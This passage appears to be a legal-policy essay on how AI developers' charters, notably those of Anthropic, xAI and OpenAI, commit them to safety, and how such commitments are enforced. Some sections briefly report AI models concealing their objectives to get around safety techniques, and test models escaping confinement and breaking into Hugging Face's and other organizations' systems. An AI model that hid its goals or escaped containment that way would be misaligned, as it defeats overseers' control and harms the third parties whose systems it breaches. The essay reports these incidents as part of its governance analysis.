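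That motive might lead lawyers to enforce a safety clause even though nobody would win damages, but it can also lead to pointless suits. The best protection against those is a clause with a simple factual trigger. If the laboratory has published its approval, a judge can decide the case quickly. Vague phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" would produce far more litigation.

Investors may be the hardest to persuade. If the clause had a one-in-ten chance each year of causing the hypothetical developer's $400 million delay, the expected cost would be $40 million a year, which a large company could easily absorb. Investors would worry more about a laboratory that refused approval indefinitely while rivals took the market.

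Investors accept outside control of a board when they benefit from it. Veto holders at Moelis, N-able and Goosehead could block large transactions, yet other people bought shares in all three companies. This shows that such vetoes don't make a company impossible to finance, but not that investors would welcome one meant to protect the public. A deadline for the laboratory to approve a model or give written reasons would make the risk easier to price.

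Section 102(d) lets a charter provision depend on any outside event, so founders could address the problem of rivals with a ban that takes effect only when, for example, two named competitors have adopted an equivalent one. No company would then have to go first. But every company might wait for the others, and each would have a motive to argue that the others' clauses weren't equivalent.

If the clause becomes too burdensome, the company can amend it. Laster notes that a Delaware charter can require a very large majority, or even unanimity, for a change, but can't be made permanently unamendable. The possibility of amendment should reassure investors but worry anyone relying on the clause. Founders who are serious about a ban could therefore repeat it in a contract with a safety organization that holds some of the company's stock. Since 2024, section 122(18) has allowed a Delaware company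 to accept detailed restrictions on its conduct in such a contract, as long as its charter could lawfully have contained them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, does not depend on shareholders for enforcement. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer breaks its framework, only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general needs no stock and has no interest in the company's profits, so SB 53 avoids the main weakness of enforcing a charter. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within thirty days. For the hypothetical developer, the maximum penalty for one violation would be a quarter of one percent of what it would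 lose by delaying the launch. A charter ban is harder to rewrite, and a court could enforce it by stopping the launch, but only if a shareholder sued.

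## What do the charters of Anthropic and xAI commit them to?

The benefit statement in Anthropic's charter, which is very different from the release ban drafted above, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". It sets no test and no level of danger at which the company must stop, and it does not mention the company's safety framework or use the word "safety". xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had an even vaguer statement, and gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024.

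Anthropic's public benefit statement is in Article III, on the charter's first page. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version, found the rest of the charter standard except for the provisions on the Long-Term Benefit Trust's stock. Its author admits to lacking the background to catch a well-hidden loophole. Anthropic has since amended the charter, but its October 2026 registration statement describes the benefit in almost the same words.

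### The change from the 2021 wording

The 2021 charter that Willison found had the same opening, but it ended with "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

The old wording was easy for a technology company to satisfy. A better model is itself a technological improvement, so almost any release would have promoted the benefit. "Improvement" also describes gains better than avoided losses. A developer that stopped someone from starting a pandemic would have prevented a terrible harm without leaving humanity better off than before. Delaware's definition of a public benefit would cover that, but "benefit" describes it more naturally than "improvement" does.

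The change had a small drawback. The words "cultural" and "social" drew directors' attention to effects of AI that people can already see, such as those on jobs or public debate. Directors who think mainly about the long term may consider these effects less.

### Reading the statement word by word

"Responsibly" is the most useful word for safety because it excludes models that the company developed recklessly, even if they do humanity some good. In the earlier example of the failed test, directors with a broad charter could defend the launch by pointing to the people who got a better tool. Under Anthropic's wording, they would also have to argue that the launch was responsible, which is hard to do when their own safety team advised against it.

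The statement does not define "responsibly." Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy is a better guide to its meaning than the practices of other leading developers, because a standard based on those practices would require no more than the industry already does. If Anthropic skipped a test it had published as part of scaling responsibly, a shareholder could cite the policy as evidence that the company had acted irresponsibly by its own standards. But the policy would only be evidence of what the charter means, and the board could rewrite the policy before skipping the test.

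Delaware already expects every PBC to operate in a "responsible and sustainable manner", a phrase Alexander treats as a mere wish. Anthropic's "responsibly" carries more weight because it is part of the company's specific public benefit, which directors must balance against the other interests.

The words "develop and maintain" in Anthropic's charter commit it to a particular means, building AI, although lawyers usually advise founders to name a goal and leave the means open. A company whose charter named only the goal of reducing the dangers of advanced AI could spend all its money on studying other firms' models or campaigning for regulation. Anthropic can do both, but if it did nothing else, it would no longer be promoting the benefit in its charter.

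"Maintain" probably means only keeping the models running and up to date, but it gives a shareholder some basis for a complaint about a developer's conduct after launch. A developer that stopped monitoring a released model for misuse, or let its safeguards weaken, would hardly be maintaining it responsibly.

A model that was "advanced" in 2021 is ordinary now, so a company that kept making models of that quality would eventually fall outside its own benefit statement. The word therefore gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the frontier, but it does not require the company to be first. A model some months behind the best would presumably still qualify.

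The last phrase begins with "for", which expresses an aim, so a bad outcome from Anthropic's AI would not by itself show that the company had neglected its benefit. "Long term" has no stated length, and it lets directors accept losses now for later gains. That can justify withholding a model that people want today, or launching a risky one if the directors think the revenue will pay for research that makes later models safer. "Humanity" excludes serving only the company's customers or a single country, but the directors decide how to weigh people's interests against each other.

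### Would the statement bar a pause or a race?

The wording easily allows a temporary pause. The company could keep maintaining its existing models, and waiting until safeguards are ready is an obvious way to develop AI responsibly. Directors could even defend a pause of several years, given the words "long term".

A permanent halt would be harder to justify under the charter. If the directors concluded that nobody could build more advanced AI safely and that Anthropic should stop for good, they could argue that a duty to develop AI responsibly does not apply when there is no responsible way to do it. That reading is reasonable, but a shareholder would have a good case that the directors were abandoning the activity named in the charter and should first propose an amendment.

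Anthropic's finances are probably a bigger obstacle to a long pause than its charter. Mowshowitz, in a detailed review of the registration statement, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, cites an amended filing from November 2 that shows revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. The computing commitments are about 24 times that revenue. Anthropic will pay for them over many years, and a short delay would not endanger it, but it needs new models to sell to meet those commitments.

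The statement does even less to prevent a race. Anthropic's founders thought the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and sales, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). On that theory, falling behind means failing to serve humanity. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A director who accepts both ideas can vote for the fastest possible schedule in the sincere belief that it is responsible.

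To show that racing had breached the directors' duties, a shareholder would need something close to an admission, such as minutes in which the directors agreed that the schedule was reckless and adopted it without weighing the danger. The word "responsibly" would help in that extreme case, but much less against directors who disagreed among themselves about the danger, took advice and decided to go ahead.

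### What Anthropic told its investors

The registration statement describes the directors' duty more exactly than Anthropic's earlier phrase "legal latitude" did. Anthropic tells investors on the cover that it is "required to balance" their financial interests with the two other interests that Delaware law protects. Investors therefore know they may lose money for the sake of those other interests, but they can't work out how much.

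The filing is unusually frank about risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and adds that people inside the company share the concern. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The two writers judge the filing by different standards. Its warnings are extraordinary for a company going public, but they are milder than the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

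Companies publish risk factors largely to protect themselves against investors who later claim they weren't warned. In a dispute over the public benefit, those disclosures could also help a shareholder suing the directors. Directors who approved a launch without asking about loss of control could not easily claim that the subject had seemed unimportant, because their own company had described it to investors. The shareholder would still have to prove that the directors hadn't asked.

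Two of the warnings are directly relevant to the benefit statement. In the first, Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If the company's tests become less reliable, so will the facts in the benefit statements it gives shareholders every two years, even if everyone involved is honest.

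Anthropic also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they have only a limited interest in preventing harm on that scale. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began. If one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would bear at most 15% of it, and a board that looked only at their interests would ignore most of the loss. The board's duties to the public and to the specific benefit require it to weigh the remaining $8.5 trillion as well.

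### The case for latitude

Anthropic's founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety while letting it earn profits for investors, and they believed the two goals went together. A board that agrees needs protection when caution seems bad for the share price, and freedom to choose its methods as the technology changes, so it has little use for a strict charter.

Protection matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor interviewed for the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, uses the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He argues that Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, could turn down a high bid from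 a buyer they considered careless. *Drakes Landing* supports this, since the court held that PBC directors have no duty to seek the best price.

A dispute with the Pentagon shows how Anthropic has used its freedom. The company refused a condition that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labeled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however it ends.

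Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its leaders will sacrifice a lot for a principle. It is weaker evidence of the charter's influence, because the benefit statement would also have allowed them to accept the government's terms, on the grounds that a strong democratic military is good for humanity in the long term. Anthropic tells investors that it is committed to working with free societies against high-tech surveillance by authoritarian governments. The charter made the refusal easier to defend, but it left the decision to Anthropic's leaders.

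### How much leeway is left

The experts in the Associated Press story worry about leaders who want something other than what is good for people, or who misjudge what that is. Sarah Kreps of Cornell describes a Silicon Valley "bubble" whose members really think they are working for the good of humanity but might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. She also expects pressure from Chinese models that answer almost any request, and wonders whether American developers will rethink their guardrails in response. Anthropic's directors could loosen the guardrails without amending the charter if they concluded that the looser version was still responsible.

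Some of Anthropic's other promises are far easier to check. It has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, which would be worth about $75 billion at its opening value, and the founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. Neither pledge is in the benefit statement or concerns how the company builds its models.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give its charter some force. The trustees can elect and remove three directors on their own. They also nominate a seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote, but the nominee needs the approval of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Gadinis points out that the trustees cannot make the directors' everyday decisions. If they think the board is being irresponsible, they have to remove directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority. He puts more hope in publicity,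 because investors in a listed company ask a lot of questions.

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Anthropic with Google and OpenAI and concludes that their legal structures have made little difference. She writes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. Her comparison with Google is the most relevant to charter wording, because Google is an ordinary company, yet Google DeepMind's mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is nearly the same as Anthropic's benefit statement.

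Google can change the mission on its website whenever it likes, and critics accuse it of abandoning "Don't Be Evil", a motto in its 2004 prospectus. Anthropic's public benefit is written into its charter, so its directors have to weigh that benefit in every decision that affects it, and can delete it only with a shareholder vote. Lévesque's conclusion is a little too sweeping, because Anthropic did not simply choose the most profitable course in the Pentagon dispute. But Anthropic did not have to amend its charter when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

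### xAI's general benefit

xAI tried the broad approach of the Model Legislation. Nevada's records, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), show that the company dates from March 9, 2023, and list it in April as a domestic corporation, without mentioning benefit status. The Information's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* revealed that status from a filing made in late November.

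xAI's stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. This is the standard general benefit, which a company in any industry could have adopted, and it did not mention AI. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* reports that xAI told the public it was building AI to speed up scientific discovery. xAI could have named that more definite aim as a specific benefit.

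The Decoder adds that Nevada required xAI to have a third party assess its impact every year and to publish a report. That probably overstates the third party's role, because laws of this type usually let a company assess itself against a third-party standard. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing a CNBC investigation, reports that xAI did not deliver the annual reports.

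xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to Nevada secretary of state records. It had been a benefit corporation for at most fourteen months, and for only about six if it became one with the November filing. The shorter period would make the missing reports easier to excuse. The company drew so little attention to the change that a year later Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation. Outsiders who relied on xAI's duty to society had no chance to object before it ended.

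A month after giving up its benefit corporation status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. By the time of MediaPost's article, the pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised were not in place, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, was suing under the Clean Air Act. The timing alone does not show that xAI dropped the status in order to use the turbines, because it could probably have used them as a benefit corporation too. Its directors would have had to consider the people of Memphis and the local air, but they could then have decided that a powerful new AI model did society more good than the turbines did harm.

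The same weakness would have appeared when Grok users created huge numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent over the 2025 holidays. *Grok Creator SpaceXAI Sues Minnesota AG to Stop Ban on Nudification* (Pearl, 2026) reports one extrapolation of 23,000 sexualized images of children. A general duty covers such harm even if no founder foresaw it. But because the company's impact is "taken as a whole", directors could have weighed the images against everything useful that Grok did. A charter provision forbidding xAI to offer a tool that makes such images would have ruled out that trade-off.

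SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk told a jury that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and that he answered yes when asked whether xAI faces that risk.

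## What does OpenAI's mission-only clause require, and what has it changed?

OpenAI's charter goes further than Anthropic's or xAI's by forbidding directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. This mission-only clause restricts the directors' reasons but does not require any particular action, such as a test, a pause or a safeguard. Nothing made public so far shows that it has changed the outcome of a decision.

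### How the clause got into the charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, a limited liability company, to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this passage to the attorneys general.

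In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would have a large stake but no control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had begun her review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC.

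Its critics replied that nonprofit control was not enough, because the directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the public benefit against other interests. Directors have the same duties whether the nonprofit or investors choose them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their successors might feel obliged to do the same. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* likewise concluded that OpenAI had to write the mission's priority into the PBC's charter.

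OpenAI's public statements moved gradually toward the mission-only clause. In a May letter to California's attorney general about a petition from civic groups, OpenAI (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions" and stressed that the nonprofit would stay in control, but did not address the point about directors' duties. In September its chair, Taylor (2025), promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the charter would establish that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". A board guided by the mission could still consider lost sales when making those decisions, but the final wording, six weeks later, rules that out.

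The attorneys general seem to deserve much of the credit for the mission-only duty. Jennings's office lists it among the commitments she secured as a condition of not objecting. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the same duty in an October 27, 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The critics had asked for the mission to come first in every decision, but they got this only for safety and security. On everything else, OpenAI's directors balance interests as the directors of any other PBC do.

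### Which reasons the clause excludes

Article III of OpenAI's charter defines the company's public benefit, called the Mission, which is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most things people can. Under a clause quoted in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the board "must solely consider the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and may not consider the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

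The mission stated in OpenAI's charter does not include the word "safe". The next sentence of the charter mentions safe development, but only as something the company "may" support. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* reports that OpenAI's earlier mission, as given in its tax filing for 2022, described AI that "safely benefits humanity", and that the filing it made in late 2025 omitted "safely". Safety therefore determines when the charter's mission-only rule applies, but directors must then pursue the much broader goal of benefiting humanity.

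Suppose OpenAI's clause applied to the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, whose directors want to launch a model that failed its safety test rather than accept a $400 million delay.

| Reason for launching on schedule | May the directors rely on it? |
|---|---|
| A delay would cost shareholders $400 million | No |
| A delay would make employees' stock less valuable | No |
| Doctors and students would get a better tool sooner | Yes, because it benefits people |
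| A more careless rival would take the lead | Yes, if the directors think humanity would be worse off |
| The revenue would pay for research on making later models safer | Arguable |

The last reason is the most troublesome, because money is also a means to the mission. OpenAI presents it that way. Taylor wrote that the restructuring would help raise the capital the mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. If a launch raised the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's stake would gain $2.6 billion. A director might sincerely call that gain a benefit to humanity, because the Foundation could spend it on curing diseases.

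The Foundation is also a shareholder, so on a stricter reading its financial interests are as irrelevant as Microsoft's. That seems the better reading, because if the Foundation's gains counted, nearly every profitable launch would count as serving the mission and the clause would exclude almost nothing. It is less clear whether directors may count revenue that the company would spend on safety research.

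Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty as broad as one to "humanity" can bind anybody. He contrasts it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case in which a businessman secretly took a valuable lease he should have told his partner about. The court could strictly enforce his duty to his partner because it knew who the partner was and what he had lost. Humanity has no such definite claim, and people want different things. This objection is good against the mission but weaker against the mission-only clause, because a ban on considering shareholders' financial interests is definite even if the goal is vague.

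The clause also changes how a court would read the board's minutes. A sentence about the $400 million shows directors doing their duty at an ordinary PBC, but in an OpenAI discussion of a failed safety test it would be evidence of a breach. Careful lawyers would keep sales figures out of the papers for such a meeting. That may help directors concentrate on the danger, though it may also lead them to describe a commercial decision in terms of the mission.

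Under OpenAI's clause, a judge has to work out why the directors voted as they did, which would be hard. The release ban drafted earlier only requires a judge to check whether a laboratory approved the model.

The charter also provides that directors meet their fiduciary duties by following the rule, and that neither they nor the company's officers are liable for complying with it. An investor who lost money because of a cautious delay would therefore have very little basis for a lawsuit. This protection is valuable if the board already wants to be careful, but it gives the board no added reason to be.

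The charter introduces the rule by stating that the board has already "considered the appropriate balance" of the relevant factors. This is presumably meant to answer the objection that a PBC's charter cannot remove the statutory balancing requirement. The attorneys general treat the provision as consistent with section 141(a), but no court appears to have ruled on it.

### Who decides what counts as safety?

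OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security issues", but the California memorandum says the term covers the actions and decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, and the PBC board's handling of the same matters. The term therefore covers a release that the committee reviews. It is less clear whether it covers the safety team's budget, a launch date promised to a large customer, or a contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain said the clause should have explicitly extended to lobbying, where a company can make a great deal of money by opposing a safety law.

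The outcome can depend on whether the board classifies an issue as commercial or as a safety issue. If it treats the launch date as commercial, it may weigh the $400 million when setting the date and apply the mission-only rule only when the test results arrive. By then the company may have announced the model and sold access to it. But under a very broad definition of safety issues, investors' interests would count in hardly any decisions, because almost every decision about a powerful model affects safety to some extent.

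A workable definition would cover any decision, from any department, that a reasonable director would expect to materially change the danger from a model. OpenAI's board could adopt such a definition without amending the company's charter, but it could also narrow the definition later.

As worded, the duty also applies only to the board. But employees decide how to run a test, how closely to supervise it and whether to report an odd result. If a manager cuts a test short to meet a sales target and the directors never hear of it, the board has not considered an interest the clause forbids.

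### What is in the charter and what is outside it

The mission-only clause is one part of a larger arrangement, and the parts that come closest to requiring safety conduct are outside the charter.

| Provision | Where it is | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The mission | Charter | Board and shareholder votes, the Foundation's consent, and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |
| The mission-only clause | Charter | Board and shareholder votes, and the Foundation's consent |
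| The Foundation's right to appoint directors and veto certain changes | Charter | Board and shareholder votes, the Foundation's consent, and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |
| The safety committee's power to halt releases | A contract and a 2024 board resolution | Agreement between the Foundation and the PBC, with notice to the attorney general |
| The stop-and-assist promise | The OpenAI Charter, a policy document | A decision by OpenAI, though its agreements with the attorneys general refer to the document |
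| Danger thresholds and safeguards | The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework | A decision by OpenAI |

The Foundation must approve any change to Article III in writing, so the other shareholders cannot delete the clause, however many votes they have. But in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, so an amendment would mostly need the consent of the people who had proposed it. In a statement that Fried and Reiter quote, OpenAI defends the shared membership as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". That is a reasonable aim for a business, but the veto protects the clause only if the Foundation's board might disagree with the PBC's.

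The attorneys general are more independent. Neither side can end the California memorandum alone, and the parties agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI therefore has an enforcer who is not a shareholder, which ordinary PBCs lack.

However, the memorandum requires the Foundation to give notice before it consents to a change in the mission, but does not expressly list changes to the mission-only clause among those that require notice. OpenAI could argue that it may delete the clause without notice if it leaves the mission alone. California would have a strong reply, because another paragraph of the memorandum records that the charter contains the clause, but the clause might already be gone by the time California could make it.

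Unlike the clause, the safety committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A committee that used this power could stop the hypothetical developer's launch.

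Even so, the committee doesn't have to act on any particular test result. Because its approval right comes from a contract, a launch against its wishes would breach the contract but not necessarily the charter. The Foundation would have to enforce that contract against a company with almost the same directors. If it didn't, the attorneys general could take action against the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission.

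The stop-and-assist promise, under which OpenAI would help a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI first, has even less force. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, notes that it applies only under specific conditions. A lawyer in Delaware's attorney general's office called the document containing this promise "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI has said little publicly about how it would decide whether a rival was close enough, or safe enough, to help.

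In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework provides for stopping further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability, and for working with outsiders on tests. The newer one has no provision for stopping, and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. OpenAI would therefore apparently face no SB 53 penalty for breaking its stricter promises, which are in the older framework.

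### The first year

The best evidence that the structure can work is the May 2026 testimony of Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model's release, that its requests for more data had delayed other releases, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee was not the rubber stamp critics had worried it would be.

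The committee's requests for delays are not much evidence about the mission-only clause. The public doesn't know when the delays happened or why, and the committee received its authority thirteen months before the clause existed, so it might have made the same requests without the clause.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only requirement in its review two months later. It noted that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has also acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

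These facts are good evidence of poor safety decisions, but they do not establish a breach of the clause. The clause does not apply to employees, and those who misjudged a warning may never have thought about shareholders. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that the directors considered the issue and let money or some other interest influence them. Not For Private Gain leaves open whether even the safety committee had heard about the earlier failures. If the charter had instead forbidden the company to run such tests without monitoring, the same facts would have been enough to prove a breach.

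Comparing OpenAI with its competitors does not show the clause's effect either. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which have no such clause, also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, although Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious.

OpenAI has also delayed its own work as a precaution. In August, when its Astra model approached a critical level of cyber capability, the company paused some training and testing until it could meet a higher security standard. A board that considered only the mission might have done this, but so might an ordinary board a month after an embarrassing security failure.

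The attorneys general of California and Delaware have begun to investigate OpenAI. California opened an inquiry in September and then served the company with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Baker (2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served one as well (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. It is particularly useful for enforcing a clause about directors' reasons, because it can compel a company to hand over the papers its directors read and the minutes of their discussions, which shareholders usually find much harder to get.

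OpenAI also had an obligation to the attorneys general to publish its first annual report on progress towards the mission, and to add a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, by about the end of October 2026. It had done neither when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The clause forbids them to consider those companies' interests in safety decisions, but an outsider could hardly tell if they did.

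The report could be the more important of the two. OpenAI could use it to define safety and security issues and explain when the committee delayed a model and what the directors knew before the Hugging Face incident. But the memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could also publish a list of charitable grants and say almost nothing about oversight.

The committee may also be short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the Foundation does no research. Even so, the description is odd because the Foundation's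 committee can stop a release.

### Pressure that never reaches the board

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, which LexBlog summarizes, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's elaborate structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". His argument offers an explanation of why the structure might achieve little.

He argues that Delaware designed the PBC for a business that already pursued profit and wanted to add a public purpose. The law protects the directors of such a business when they give up some profit for the public's sake. OpenAI was instead a charity that wanted to make profit legitimate, so the same protection covers directors who give up some of the mission for profit. The usual charter provision that frees directors from damages also shields the decisions that a charity's supporters would most want someone to police. And because OpenAI's mission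 is so diffuse, a court has no benchmark for deciding whether the directors gave up too much of it.

The mission-only clause partly addresses Goldblatt's criticism. On safety issues, OpenAI's directors may not trade the mission for profit, so they cannot defend doing so as careful balancing. The criticism still applies fully to decisions that nobody classifies as safety issues, which probably include most decisions that determine how fast the company moves.

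Goldblatt lists three dangers that even a stricter PBC law would miss: commercial pressure that never triggers a formal review, a government that coerces a company, and executives who act without consulting anyone. The Hugging Face incident supports his concern about formal reviews. The structure's clearest checkpoint is a model's release, but the trouble began weeks earlier, during training and testing, as employees made routine decisions about whether to continue. The safety committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have set rules for testing, but it would have had to know there was a problem.

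Goldblatt's evidence about governments is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic refused the government's terms at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate legal structure, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt concludes that the difference was "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

That conclusion is plausible, but a single dispute is limited evidence for it. OpenAI's leaders may have honestly believed that working with the Pentagon was good for humanity, in which case the mission did not require them to resist. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If it didn't, the episode illustrates the undefined scope of safety and security more than it shows how the committee would handle a case brought to it.

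Goldblatt thinks the structure cannot prevent failure but can make it visible, attach consequences to it, and give outsiders grounds to respond. The two subpoenas fit that description fairly well. The attorneys general may well have been able to investigate a serious cyberattack without their agreements with OpenAI, but the agreements give them specific promises to compare with the company's conduct.

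### The case against mission guardians

Critics of OpenAI mostly fear that its directors will do too little for safety, but Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, argue that they could also do too much. They call OpenAI's nonprofit directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because the directors choose their own successors, answer to no one else and can override investors. Fried and Reiter write that such directors may cause "double trouble" by harming both investors and the mission.

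Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, the two sides settled disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

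They see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors left. Some of the researchers best known for caution later founded competing companies, so OpenAI may have ended up less safe.

Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring does little to reduce this risk, partly because the mission-only clause makes directors ignore investors on safety issues, so they could again take a step that nearly destroys the company. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any twelve months if two-thirds of their votes support it, but the Foundation appoints the replacements. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, under which a large enough majority of shareholders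 can end the trust that appoints directors. They admit that this "kill switch" makes the trust more likely to do too little.

One reply is that the clause stops directors from weighing investors' interests, but does not require them to ignore how investors and employees will react. If dismissing a chief executive would send the whole staff to a less careful competitor, that affects whether the dismissal would benefit humanity, so directors who consider only the mission should still take it into account. The directors in 2023 may have misjudged the reaction, and a different legal duty would not have prevented that.

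Someone who cares mainly about safety could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the events of 2023, that the directors were too weak and needed more staff and public support. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last because the employees and Microsoft had more practical power.

Two companies are also a very small sample. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well elsewhere, and that the directors in both cases may have had motives other than the mission. They also say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society overall, since their aim is to point out a neglected risk. The risk is real, but OpenAI's record since the restructuring gives more support to the traditional worry. Its guardians have requested a few delays without resistance, and there is no public sign that they intervened before the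 Hugging Face incident.
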